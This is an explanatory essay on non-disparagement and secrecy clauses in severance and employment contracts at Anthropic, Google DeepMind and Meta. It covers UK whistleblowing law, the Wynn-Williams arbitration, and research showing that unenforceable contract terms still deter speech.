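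For a sense of what ordinary severance is worth, Twitter and Salesforce were offering up to three and five months of pay and benefits respectively in early 2023, as Fortune reported. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and her employer offers her three months' pay to sign. If she refuses, she certainly loses

0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000.

That equals the expected loss of the OpenAI engineer in the earlier example, who saw a 5% chance of losing $2 million. On average, then, refusing a routine severance offer can cost a person as much as defying a threat she thinks the company is unlikely to carry out. But in the worst case, the OpenAI engineer could lose most of her wealth, while the engineer with the severance offer knows exactly how much she would give up and keeps everything she has already earned.

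Nanda is only one person, but his case suggests that a modest offer can persuade people to sign away their right to criticize a company, even when nobody rushes or threatens them. He wrote that in hindsight he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing the agreement, though he wasn't sure what he would do if he could choose again. He had much better conditions for deciding than people leaving OpenAI did. Anthropic recommended and paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate for him, and was willing to pay for a lawyer he chose himself instead.

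### What Anthropic promised afterwards

Three months after the dispute, Anthropic addressed non-disparagement in its main safety document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the version that took effect on 15 October 2024, the company promised not to bind staff, job applicants or former staff to any non-disparagement term that "could impede or discourage them" from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

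The same two sentences appear in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In February 2026 Anthropic issued what it calls a comprehensive rewrite of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped a much larger commitment, which was to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but kept the non-disparagement promise. That promise appears word for word in version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026.

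This promise is stronger than McCandlish's in one way. He had offered not to enforce the clause against safety concerns, and the policy also rules out clauses that *could discourage* people from raising them, even if the company never means to enforce those clauses. The promise is weaker in another way, because he had spoken of removing the terms, and the policy lets Anthropic keep using them with exceptions.

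The governance section that contains the promise does not define what counts as a safety concern. The policy as a whole deals with catastrophic risks, so a lawyer could argue for a narrow reading. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff could not be sure that the exception covered her. The promise also does not affect ordinary confidentiality clauses, so she might be free to say she was worried about a model but not to give her evidence.

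Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it and so might catch a bad clause. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy limited this duty to "major contracts (i.e., deployment partnerships)". Version 3.4 changes "i.e." to "e.g.", which makes partnerships only an example. Still, few people would call one engineer's severance letter a major contract, so the duty probably doesn't cover the severance template. Staff can report suspected violations of the policy through a company channel. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments.

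The policy alone cannot show whether the severance papers comply with it. The proper test would be a signed agreement from after October 2024. A prominent resignation in 2026 provides weaker evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit over concerns about AI safety two months before his equity would have vested. His public resignation post drew more than 115 million views, and he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon evidently felt free to speak, but companies often offer no severance to people who resign, so he may never have been asked to sign a non-disparagement clause.

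### How far "standard" works as a defence

McCandlish described the terms as standard, and the evidence supports him. In the LessWrong discussion, a start-up founder reported having two severance templates, one from a leading investor's HR team and one from a leading law firm. Both templates and the top three results of a web search contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The founder also asked Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which estimated that 70–80% of start-ups would use a similar non-disparagement clause and 80–90% a similar confidentiality clause. Those percentages are only a model's guess. The templates are better evidence, and they match the law firms' guidance and press reports about severance generally.

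The founder posted the law firm's wording. Its confidentiality clause covers the "terms and contents" of the letter and the negotiations over it, while Nanda's also covered the "existence" of the agreement. Someone bound by the law firm's version could say that she had a severance agreement, but if she added that it stopped her from criticising the company, she would arguably be revealing its contents. Nanda's agreement therefore required only a little more secrecy than the ordinary form.

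American employers already had a reason to review these clauses. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together, had recently restricted both of them in severance agreements. One employment lawyer expected the decision to shift power towards employees. It did not affect Nanda's agreement, which he had signed the year before and relied on British law. But a company that still used both clauses by default in the United States in May 2024 had failed to reread them, had decided to keep them, or had advice that the decision did not affect it.

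A standard clause can also be wrong for a particular company. McCandlish gave two other examples of corporate boilerplate that Anthropic had changed to suit its mission. It had replaced standard shareholder governance with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to appoint directors, and had added the Responsible Scaling Policy to standard risk management. He meant these examples as reassurance, but they also show that the founders knew ordinary corporate documents could work against their mission and had rewritten the ones that dealt with control of the company. Anthropic did not change its severance template until after OpenAI's became a scandal.

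The company also didn't need such a broad clause to protect itself. Another participant in the discussion described a narrower one, under which an employer pays a dismissed employee not to complain about the dismissal. She can tell people about the agreement, and she can still criticise the company years later on the basis of public information. An employer worried about one-sided accounts of a firing would get most of what it wanted from this clause.

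### How wording survives without a defender

A clause can stay in contracts for decades even though hardly anyone would defend it. The best-known study of this, *The 3½ Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2013), examines the *pari passu* clause in government bonds, which promises that a debt will rank equally with the government's other debts. In 2000 a hedge fund that held defaulted Peruvian debt persuaded a court in Brussels that the clause barred Peru from paying its other creditors unless it paid the fund too. Peru settled for more than $50 million. Most specialists thought the court had misread the clause, and a few extra words in new bonds would have ruled out that reading.

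Gulati and Scott examined more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners. They found that hardly any issuer tried to clarify the clause in the years after 2000, even though its wording had proved dangerous. The lawyers they interviewed disagreed about its purpose, and some explained it with stories about its origin that the historical record did not support. Gulati and Scott put much of the blame on how large law firms work. The firms depend on a high volume of deals, their lawyers start from the documents of the last deal, and nobody earns anything by improving the form.

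Keeping a standard clause can also be sensible. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) describes two benefits that a company gives up by writing its own. Lawyers know the standard wording and courts may already have interpreted it, and later disputes over the same words will clarify their meaning for everyone who uses them. A company may therefore reasonably keep wording that it would never have chosen from scratch. Kahan and Klausner's earlier article, *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (1996), adds that lawyers have their own motive for using standard clauses. A lawyer takes the blame alone if a clause they invented fails, but shares it with the rest of the profession if the usual clause fails.

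A severance template can last in much the same way. A young company gets a form from its law firm, and HR uses it for the first dismissal, then copies that agreement for later ones. By the thirtieth, a manager who wants to drop a clause must explain why this employee deserves better terms than the previous twenty-nine, and a lawyer must check whether anything else in the document depends on the clause. Each reuse makes a change look riskier, even though it doesn't show whether the clause is any good.

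The costs also fall in the wrong place. Suppose a redraft takes $5,000 of lawyers' time, and a better clause is worth $300 to the company each time it uses the form. Nobody handling a single departure would spend $5,000 to gain $300. Over 40 departures the gain is

40 × $300 = $12,000,

which easily repays the work, but only someone responsible for all 40 would have a reason to pay for it.

For a non-disparagement clause, even $300 may be too high, because most of the benefit of removing it goes to the public and the departing employee. The company loses some protection for its reputation, so its net benefit could be negative. It is much less puzzling that a company keeps a clause that works in its favour than that Peru and its lenders kept the *pari passu* clause, whose risk they bore themselves.

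Most of the drawbacks of changing standard wording that Kahan and Klausner describe are also small here. An investor may distrust a bond with unfamiliar wording, but few departing employees will object to the removal of a clause requiring their silence. A company does not need court rulings on a clause it no longer uses. Anthropic started its review two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, and it released Nanda soon after he asked. The research therefore explains fairly well how the clause could have survived while nobody at Anthropic was thinking about it, but it provides little reason to keep the clause once somebody was.

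The bond market did eventually change. American courts applied a reading like the Brussels one to Argentina in 2012, with far more money at stake, and in 2014 a trade body, the International Capital Market Association, published a revised clause that many governments then adopted. The change required both a frightening example and a ready-made replacement. OpenAI's embarrassment was probably the frightening example for Anthropic, though McCandlish did not say what had prompted the review.

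### When a departing employee objects

Somebody at Anthropic, or a lawyer acting for it, picked the severance template, and somebody decided to offer it by default. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a sensible way to judge these decisions. If a lawyer's first draft contained the clauses without prompting and no employee ever objected, the company had been careless. It would be considerably worse if its leaders had asked for the clauses, or had kept them after a departing employee wanted them removed.

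Nanda's agreement falls somewhere in between. His lawyer negotiated changes, including two exceptions to the secrecy clause that Nanda had asked for. The secrecy and non-disparagement clauses also both allow for his farewell letter to colleagues. Someone acting for Anthropic therefore edited this wording in 2022, so the company can't say that nobody had looked at it. But Nanda did not contest having a secret non-disparagement clause, so nobody had to defend it, and nothing in his account suggests that a founder saw the draft.

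A critic of Anthropic's leadership has since reported that at least one employee asked the company to change the non-disparagement terms, and that it refused. The critic gives no name, date or document, so the report deserves only limited weight. If it is true, someone at Anthropic considered the clause and chose to keep it, so its continued use after that can't be blamed on the template.

Even a successful objection may leave the template unchanged. In a related discussion, a former employee of Wave, a money-transfer company, described negotiating severance papers with both a non-disparagement clause and a ban on mentioning the agreement. A lawyer had called the papers pretty standard. The employee was prepared to walk away over the secrecy clause, and Wave removed it, though presumably only from that one agreement. Another former Wave employee had barely noticed the terms of their own agreement.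 Whoever handles such an objection is usually trying to settle one departure, and the quickest way to do that is to edit that employee's agreement.

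## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism in UK employment contracts

In 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters found that their employment contracts banned them from criticising Google in public for the rest of their lives. Many had accepted the ban as a condition of the job, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Anthropic had already put similar non-disparagement terms in some of its foreign employment contracts.

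When a recruit signs the clause, she doesn't yet know what she will see at the company or might want to say about it, whereas a departing employee reading an exit agreement does. She may then forget the clause for years, because she doesn't have to sign anything else for it to take effect when she leaves. The clause also covers people who resign, whom severance agreements often miss. And it avoids a weakness in OpenAI's release, which offered departing staff nothing they had not already earned, because DeepMind's recruits got a job and a salary in return for signing.

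### Liguori's resignation and the search through old contracts

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She later objected to Google's military work, first to Project Nimbus and then to an April 2026 contract that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".

Breese reports that Liguori first raised the issue inside the company in August 2025, when she had just returned from maternity leave. She wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles in internal channels, but she said those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaching a policy against "aggressive language". More than 600 employees, including Liguori, unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal.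 Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company was worth about $3.5 trillion. She still published her resignation letter and gave interviews. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she encouraged others to do the same, arguing that the boundaries people perceive differ from "the real boundaries". Her own experience is limited evidence for that, because suing a new mother protesting about war would have been terrible publicity for Google, and a less prominent critic could not count on the same restraint.

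She objected to what Google was already doing, and Biddle contrasts her with researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. But the ban applied to both kinds of criticism, so her case worried colleagues who did not object to the military contracts. They checked their own employment contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

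The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. It had examined a contract and interviewed two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). That is good evidence that the clause existed, but it does not show how many people had signed it, and Google has not disclosed a number. One of the employees told the Post that the public "deserves to know" about the technology's harms, and that people often learned of them only because staff spoke out.

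### An assurance in place of an amendment

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. Google also pointed to internal channels for concerns about safety and responsibility. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," the spokesperson said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

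The old contracts are hard to reconcile with that last statement, unless the dialogue was meant to stay inside the company. The word "recently" also matters, because if Google revised the template before Liguori resigned, someone there had already seen a reason to drop the lifetime ban but left existing staff to find out for themselves.

Staff wanted Google to remove the ban from the contracts they had already signed. One of them told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google had reread the clause and removed it for new hires, so it can't say it left the ban in older contracts through inattention.

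How far staff could rely on the executive's assurance depends partly on its exact words, which press reports paraphrase differently. Breese reports that Google *will not* enforce the clause against former staff, Radar Digital that Google *does not* apply it to them, and The A.V. Club that Google *doesn't plan to*. Only the first is clearly a promise. The second describes current practice, and the third is only an intention, like the one in some of OpenAI's release letters.

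English law gives some protection to people who rely on a promise like this. Under *promissory estoppel*, a company that clearly promises not to enforce a contractual right may be unable to break that promise if doing so would be unfair to someone who has relied on it. But the rule often only suspends the right, and the company may be able to revive it for the future by giving reasonable notice. A researcher who published a critical article this year would probably be safe, but she could be less confident about publishing a book in five years, when Google may have different executives.

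Whether the assurance was written or spoken could also matter. OpenAI's exit agreement required any changes to be in writing and signed, and the UK Supreme Court upheld a similar requirement in 2018, in *Rock Advertising v MWB*. If DeepMind's contracts contain such a requirement, an executive's spoken assurance would not have amended them, and a former employee would have to rely on estoppel.

A written amendment would remove Google's right to enforce the ban. The researcher could show it to a publisher, a new employer or her own lawyer without having to prove what an executive had said at a meeting or that she had relied on it. Google could give up the ban for everyone who had ever accepted it, without renegotiating each contract, by signing a single *deed*, a formal document that is binding even if the other side gives nothing in return. Since this would take little effort, Google's preference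 for an assurance is hard to justify, though the dispute had been public for only a few days when these reports appeared.

Even with the assurance and the new contracts, current employees still cannot criticise Google publicly. Few employers allow that, and Google can reasonably ask staff to raise problems internally first. Raising a concern internally might get a botched safety test repeated even if it could never reverse a Pentagon contract, so Liguori's failure to change Google's military policy does not prove that the internal channels are useless. But an employee who finds that they don't work cannot say so publicly until she leaves.

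### What UK law already voids

Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, set out in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The section applies to both employment contracts and exit agreements, regardless of when the worker signed. It voids a ban on criticism only where the ban would prevent a protected disclosure, and leaves the rest of the clause in the contract.

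To qualify, a worker must reasonably believe that the information she discloses tends to show a kind of wrongdoing listed in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these.

She then has to tell the right person. The legal test is easiest if she tells her employer, and stricter if she tells a regulator on an official list. The whistleblowing charity Protect warns in *43J* that the section is "not a magic bullet" and that protection is generally much harder to get for disclosures to the media. For those, she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. She usually also needs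 a particular reason for going to the media, such as having already told her employer or fearing retaliation for telling them.

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which introduced these rules, does not require such a reason if the wrongdoing is "of an exceptionally serious nature". It required good faith until Parliament dropped that condition in 2013. A researcher who believed her company was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model might rely on this route, but she would not learn whether a tribunal agreed with her until after she had spoken.

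Suppose a former DeepMind researcher knows that a new model failed a test of whether it would help people make toxins, and that managers recorded a pass. If she reports this to a suitable regulator with evidence, she is probably protected, and the ban on criticism can't stop her. If she gives the same evidence to a newspaper, her protection depends on what she tried first and whether a tribunal thinks going public was reasonable. If she writes that Google is racing ahead irresponsibly and that its leaders don't take safety seriously, she probably has no protection, because she is expressing an opinion with little specific information in it. The contract bans this last statement most clearly, even though it is an ordinary contribution to public debate about AI.

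The Act may also fail to protect some warnings about future risks. It covers a danger to health or safety that has occurred, is occurring or "is likely to" occur. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a feared breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If tribunals apply that reading to safety, a researcher who thinks a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster would not be protected on this ground, even though most people would want to hear from her. She would need another basis, such as evidence that the company had broken a law or was hiding an existing danger.

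Liguori's view that developing general-purpose AI will do more harm than good is an opinion. She also told Ette Media that Google's staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. That is closer to information about possible wrongdoing, but she would still have to connect it to one of the wrongs listed in the Act and justify telling the media.

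A pending claim by another AI engineer may show how tribunals view such protests. He emailed DeepMind colleagues and distributed flyers accusing Google of providing military AI to forces committing genocide, and he argues that this was whistleblowing. Google disputes his account and concluded that he had resigned, which he denies, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. The tribunal may have to decide whether a flyer contains enough information to qualify as whistleblowing, and whether telling colleagues counts as telling the employer. Because his case is about losing his job, it may not settle what former employees are allowed to say.

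Even where the law doesn't protect criticism, Google would have trouble enforcing the ban. To win substantial damages, it would normally have to prove a financial loss, which would be hard to trace to a single engineer's interview. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it difficult to get a court order stopping publication before a trial. A judge might also consider a lifelong ban too broad to uphold. But a former employee would have to pay lawyers to make these arguments, and the loser in the English High Court usually pays most of the winner's costs.

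### The November 2026 proposals

Later in November, the British government announced a crackdown on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), its term for any agreement with a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised that from January 2027 victims of crime would be able to speak out even if they had signed an NDA (So, 2026, *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*). Workers who experience or witness harassment would get similar protection, and any clause silencing them in a new agreement would automatically be void, according to *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson* (Jones, 2026).

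The workplace rules come from the Employment Rights Act 2025, which adds section 202A to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Irwin Mitchell's *Non-Disclosure Agreements* explains that they apply to employment contracts as well as settlements, and Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026) confirms that they cover non-disparagement clauses. They therefore apply to the type of document that DeepMind's staff signed.

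The Employment Rights Act 2025's new limits on silencing terms will do little for DeepMind staff who want to speak about safety, because they cover only harassment and discrimination, including the employer's response to complaints. A researcher hired in February 2027 could describe how her managers handled a harassment complaint, but the new limits would not help her describe how they handled a failed safety test. The limits also will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, so they exclude older DeepMind contracts. Staff with those contracts gained more from a smaller change on 6 April 2026, when sexual harassment became a ground for a protected disclosure, according to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 overrides terms that would prevent such disclosures, in old contracts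 as well as new ones. Parliament could extend this protection to AI safety by adding serious risks from AI to the list of wrongdoing that staff can disclose.

Some campaigners want to stop lawyers from writing such clauses at all. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (Moran, 2026), the MP Layla Moran describes women who reported sexual assaults at an Oxford college and were then asked to sign gagging orders. The orders were not legally binding, but the women believed they could not talk even to their doctors. Moran wants a ban on drafting clauses that hide harassment, discrimination or bullying in any civil case. Section 43J leaves void terms in the contract, where they can still deter people from speaking, and a drafting ban would also prevent this.

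The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, already threatens action over the improper use of NDAs. Its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said a client's interests never justify "silencing people who have a legitimate issue to raise". She was speaking about abuses of power such as harassment, and it is uncertain whether the regulator would pursue a solicitor over a technology company's employment template. But a lawyer has a much stronger reason to reread a clause if including it puts her career at risk than if she is only trying to protect the client.

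### Non-competes and paid notice

DeepMind's contracts can also delay a researcher's next job through a *non-compete clause*, which bars a departing employee from working for competitors for a fixed time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some UK staff to non-competes of up to a year. Former employees told the publication that six months was common for people working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. Some received pay during the non-compete period, and some had long notice periods in which they did little work. Google said that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

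Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff were contacting him "in despair" about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Microsoft competes with Google for researchers, so he had an interest in the matter. Staff who were happy with a paid year off would also have had no reason to write to him.

California, where Google is based, refuses to enforce most non-competes. English courts will enforce one if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. The speed of AI research gives both sides an argument about what is reasonable. A researcher can say that her knowledge will be out of date in a few months, so a year-long ban is excessive. Google can answer that a few months' lead is very valuable, and that she could give it away in her first week at a competitor.

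How much a non-compete restricts a researcher leaving for a safety job depends largely on where she is going. Anthropic's safety team belongs to a direct competitor, and she could hardly work there without drawing on what she knew about Gemini, so Google's fear of losing secrets is reasonable even if her motives are good. A university, government institute or charity that tests models does not sell a competing product, so a typical non-compete probably would not cover it. But an evaluator may work closely with Google's competitors, so a cautious researcher would want Google's written consent before accepting the job. A small charity with 18 months of funding might not be able to wait for her, since a one-year delay would leave time for only six months of work.

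A long notice period applies to a departing researcher whatever she does next. It also delays when she can speak, because she remains an employee until it ends. Until then, Google's assurance to former staff does not cover her, and even under the new contracts she may not criticise the company publicly. A researcher who resigned in March over a model's safety, with six months' notice, would have to wait until September to speak freely, and by then the model might have been in public use for months. The government has promised to restrict non-competes, but employers still had little clarity about its plans after the October 2026 Budget, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. A limit on non-competes alone would not shorten her notice period, though Google could release her from it early.

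## Whether a clause silences people when it is enforced and when it is not

Google told its UK staff that it would not enforce its lifetime ban on criticism. That assurance matters a great deal if such clauses silence people only when a company takes action, but much less if people obey them anyway. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, did take action against a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams. Her criticism was mostly about a social network, but she had signed the kind of severance agreement that AI companies also use.

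### Meta's action against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook (now Meta) from 2011 to 2017. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in which she accuses executives of sexual harassment, courting the Chinese government and letting advertisers target teenagers when they felt worthless.

Unlike DeepMind's recruits, Wynn-Williams signed her promise not to criticise the company when she left. Her *Complaint* (2026), the lawsuit she filed against Meta in June 2026, dates the promise to a severance agreement of 7 September 2017, two weeks after Facebook fired her. Meta relies on the same agreement, as TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment* confirms. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, instead says she signed when she joined, which the legal papers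 contradict.

She agreed not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products or its management. The word "critical" makes this broader than OpenAI's clause, which covered only statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. An exception allowed her to give honest opinions in a later job, provided they were not disparaging.

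Meta says Wynn-Williams accepted $780,000 in return, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she also had to sign to keep her family's health cover and to claim back more than $300,000 of her own money she had spent on company travel, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. She alleges that Facebook then refused to repay most of it. If she is right, the company used money it already owed her to secure her silence, much as OpenAI used equity that staff had already earned. Meta disputes her case.

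For about seven years Facebook had no occasion to enforce the clause, and in that time it made public commitments that seemed to conflict with it. In 2018 it stopped forcing staff to take sexual harassment claims to *arbitration*, a private process that replaces a court. In 2022 its board told shareholders that the company did not require or encourage its personnel to "remain silent about harassment or discrimination". Wynn-Williams says she relied on these statements when she decided to publish, and argues that they stop Meta from enforcing the agreement against her.

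The statements were weaker than she makes them sound. The board was describing the company's current employment agreements and said nothing about releasing people from old severance terms. Her memoir goes well beyond harassment, so even a generous reading of the statements might not protect the chapters on China. But the board didn't exclude old agreements, and a former employee could easily have concluded that the company no longer wanted to silence people like her. Meta did not have to choose between its public position and her contract until she published.

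Wynn-Williams's publisher, Macmillan, announced her book on 5 March 2025, and Meta asked for emergency arbitration two days later. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. She says Meta sent the notice to an email address that no longer worked, although it had others for her. Macmillan attended and argued that it was not bound by an agreement it had never signed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief.

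On 12 March he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and to make no critical comments about Meta, even if she believed them to be true. He also ordered her to retract earlier ones where she could. He had no power over Macmillan, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

Meta has since described the ruling as more final than it was. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), the company said an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke Wynn-Williams's agreement. Gowen had not heard her side, and he had found only that Meta would probably win, according to *Meta Blocks Ex-Exec From Promoting Tell-All Memoir* (Atkins, 2025). A second arbitrator scheduled the full hearing for October 2026. In late November, Wynn-Williams told a London audience that she still could not discuss her own case, according to *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make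 UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

### What enforcement cost her

Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the agreement. At that rate, sixteen critical remarks would cost her more than the $780,000 she received for signing. Doctorow (2026), in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, puts the company's total demand at $111 million. If that consisted only of the fixed sums, it would represent

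$111,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 2,220 breaches.

Meta is also asking for other damages and for her income from the book, so the total may be made up differently. It wants a further $1,500 for each breach of the arbitrator's order, as opposed to the agreement, plus its legal fees.

The order has also affected what Wynn-Williams can do when she isn't promoting the book. She kept speaking at British events about subjects such as AI and digital warfare, and says she never mentioned Meta or her memoir. Meta sent a lawyer to one event to take photographs. In March 2026 it argued that she had broken the order because other people there had mentioned the book or held up a copy. The second arbitrator told her that she would probably breach the order by appearing anywhere she should expect her presence to help sell copies. He declined to say how this applied to particular events.

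She responded on 31 May by sitting silently on stage for an hour at the Hay literary festival in Wales. British sales of her book rose by 304.5% the following week, according to The Guardian's *Sales of Meta whistleblower's memoir soar after Hay festival 'silencing'* (2026). Meta then asked for more sanctions. Its complaint that she is using the dispute to sell books has some basis, since appearing silently on stage is good publicity. But she had few safe options, because cancelling would also have drawn attention and Meta already regarded the other two speakers as its critics.

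Enforcement backfired on Meta in terms of sales, but it worked well at limiting what Wynn-Williams herself could say. She says she has turned down hundreds of invitations to talk about the book, including from the British and European parliaments, and has put off deciding on invitations to speak about AI. A promise about a job that ended in 2017 was still limiting what she said about a different technology nine years later. In an essay that Wilkins quotes, she describes rehearsing sentences in case a word brings "the next legal letter".

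The agreement was mutual, so Facebook had also promised not to disparage her. Two days before the emergency order, a Meta spokesman posted that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". She alleges that this broke the promise, but the order restrained only her. The side with more lawyers can enforce a mutual clause far more easily.

Her lawsuit asks a federal court to cancel the order and to declare the non-disparagement and arbitration clauses unenforceable. Her lawyers have also asked the judge to suspend the order while the case continues, according to Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). Meta says she agreed to arbitration when she took the money. Her free speech argument is difficult because the US constitution restrains the government, and people can usually sign away a right to speak.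 Her claims under employment law may do better. Even if she wins on every claim and the clause is found to have been invalid from the start, she will already have lost the book's launch and more than a year of normal public life because of it.

### Clauses that no court would enforce

Wynn-Williams says the clause kept her from speaking fully for years before Meta took any action over it. That is plausible, but it is one person's account in a lawsuit, and she might have waited for other reasons, such as her young children and serious health problems. Researchers have studied the question in much larger samples, though mostly by looking at promises about things other than speech.

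The biggest body of evidence is about non-competes, which employers use even in California and the few other US states that refuse to enforce them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to compare people who had signed a non-compete with people who had not, in states that enforce them and states that don't. Signers changed jobs less often, and those who moved were less likely to join a competitor. The pattern was similar in both groups of states.

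The survey also suggests that the clause worked by leading signers to turn down competitors' offers. Signers looked for work and received offers about as often as everyone else, so employers did not seem to be avoiding them. But roughly two in five signers who had turned down an offer from a competitor gave the non-compete as a reason, even where courts would not enforce it. People who thought their employer would probably sue were more likely to have refused for that reason.

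The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody assigned the non-competes at random. An employer that uses them may also offer more training or better prospects, which would keep people in their jobs too. The reasons people gave for refusing offers partly address this problem, but they depend on memory, and people can easily blame a contract for a decision that had several causes.

Prescott and Starr (2024) used the same survey in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* to find out what signers believed about the law. About 70% of those with an unenforceable non-compete believed that a court would enforce it. The researchers then told a random subset of respondents what their state's law was. This changed their beliefs and what they said they would do about a future job offer, but many still counted the clause as a reason to stay away from a competitor.

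Because the information was given to respondents at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between signers and non-signers. However, respondents were predicting their own behaviour minutes after reading a few lines in a questionnaire. Advice from their own lawyers might have a bigger effect. On the other hand, saying in a survey that one would defy a former employer is easier than doing it.

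Tenants behave in much the same way. Meirav Furth-Matzkin, a legal scholar, examined 70 leases from the Boston area in 2017 and found that landlords often included terms that Massachusetts law does not allow. For *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019), she ran an experiment in which renters read different versions of a lease and decided what they would do about a problem in the home. Those whose lease contained an unenforceable term were about eight times as likely to accept a cost that the law puts on the landlord.

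Only the wording differed between the groups, so the wording must have caused the gap. The size of the gap is harder to apply elsewhere, because the ratio of eight partly reflects how few renters gave up their rights when the lease did not mislead them. The problems were also imaginary, and a broken heater is very different from a dispute over a dangerous AI model. Still, the experiment shows that a term can change behaviour when nobody threatens to use it and the reader has no history with the other side.

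None of these people had promised to keep quiet. The closest evidence on people who had is *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), by the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr. In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois brought in laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. The economists looked at reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers anonymously, before and after the laws, and compared them with reviews from other states.

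After the laws, reviewers in the three states rated their employers lower and reported more negative information, including more harassment. They also became less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job. The average changes were modest, but the average includes many people who had never signed a broad NDA or had nothing unlawful to report, so the effect on everyone else was presumably larger.

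The laws came soon after the #MeToo movement, which encouraged people everywhere to report harassment and may have had more influence in the states that passed the laws. Comparing states removes only the influence they shared, so #MeToo may explain part of the result. The laws' publicity may also have had an effect separate from their legal force. They applied mainly to new agreements, and most reviewers would have signed theirs earlier, so some may have spoken because they had heard that NDAs were weaker now, even though their own had not changed. If so, the study is further evidence that people act on what they believe about their contracts.

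### How beliefs keep people quiet

An engineer who is thinking of publishing a criticism has to guess several things. Let *q* be the chance that the company sues her, *c* what it would cost her to defend the case, *w* the chance that the company wins, and *d* the damages she would then pay. The expected cost of speaking is

*q* × (*c* + *w* × *d*).

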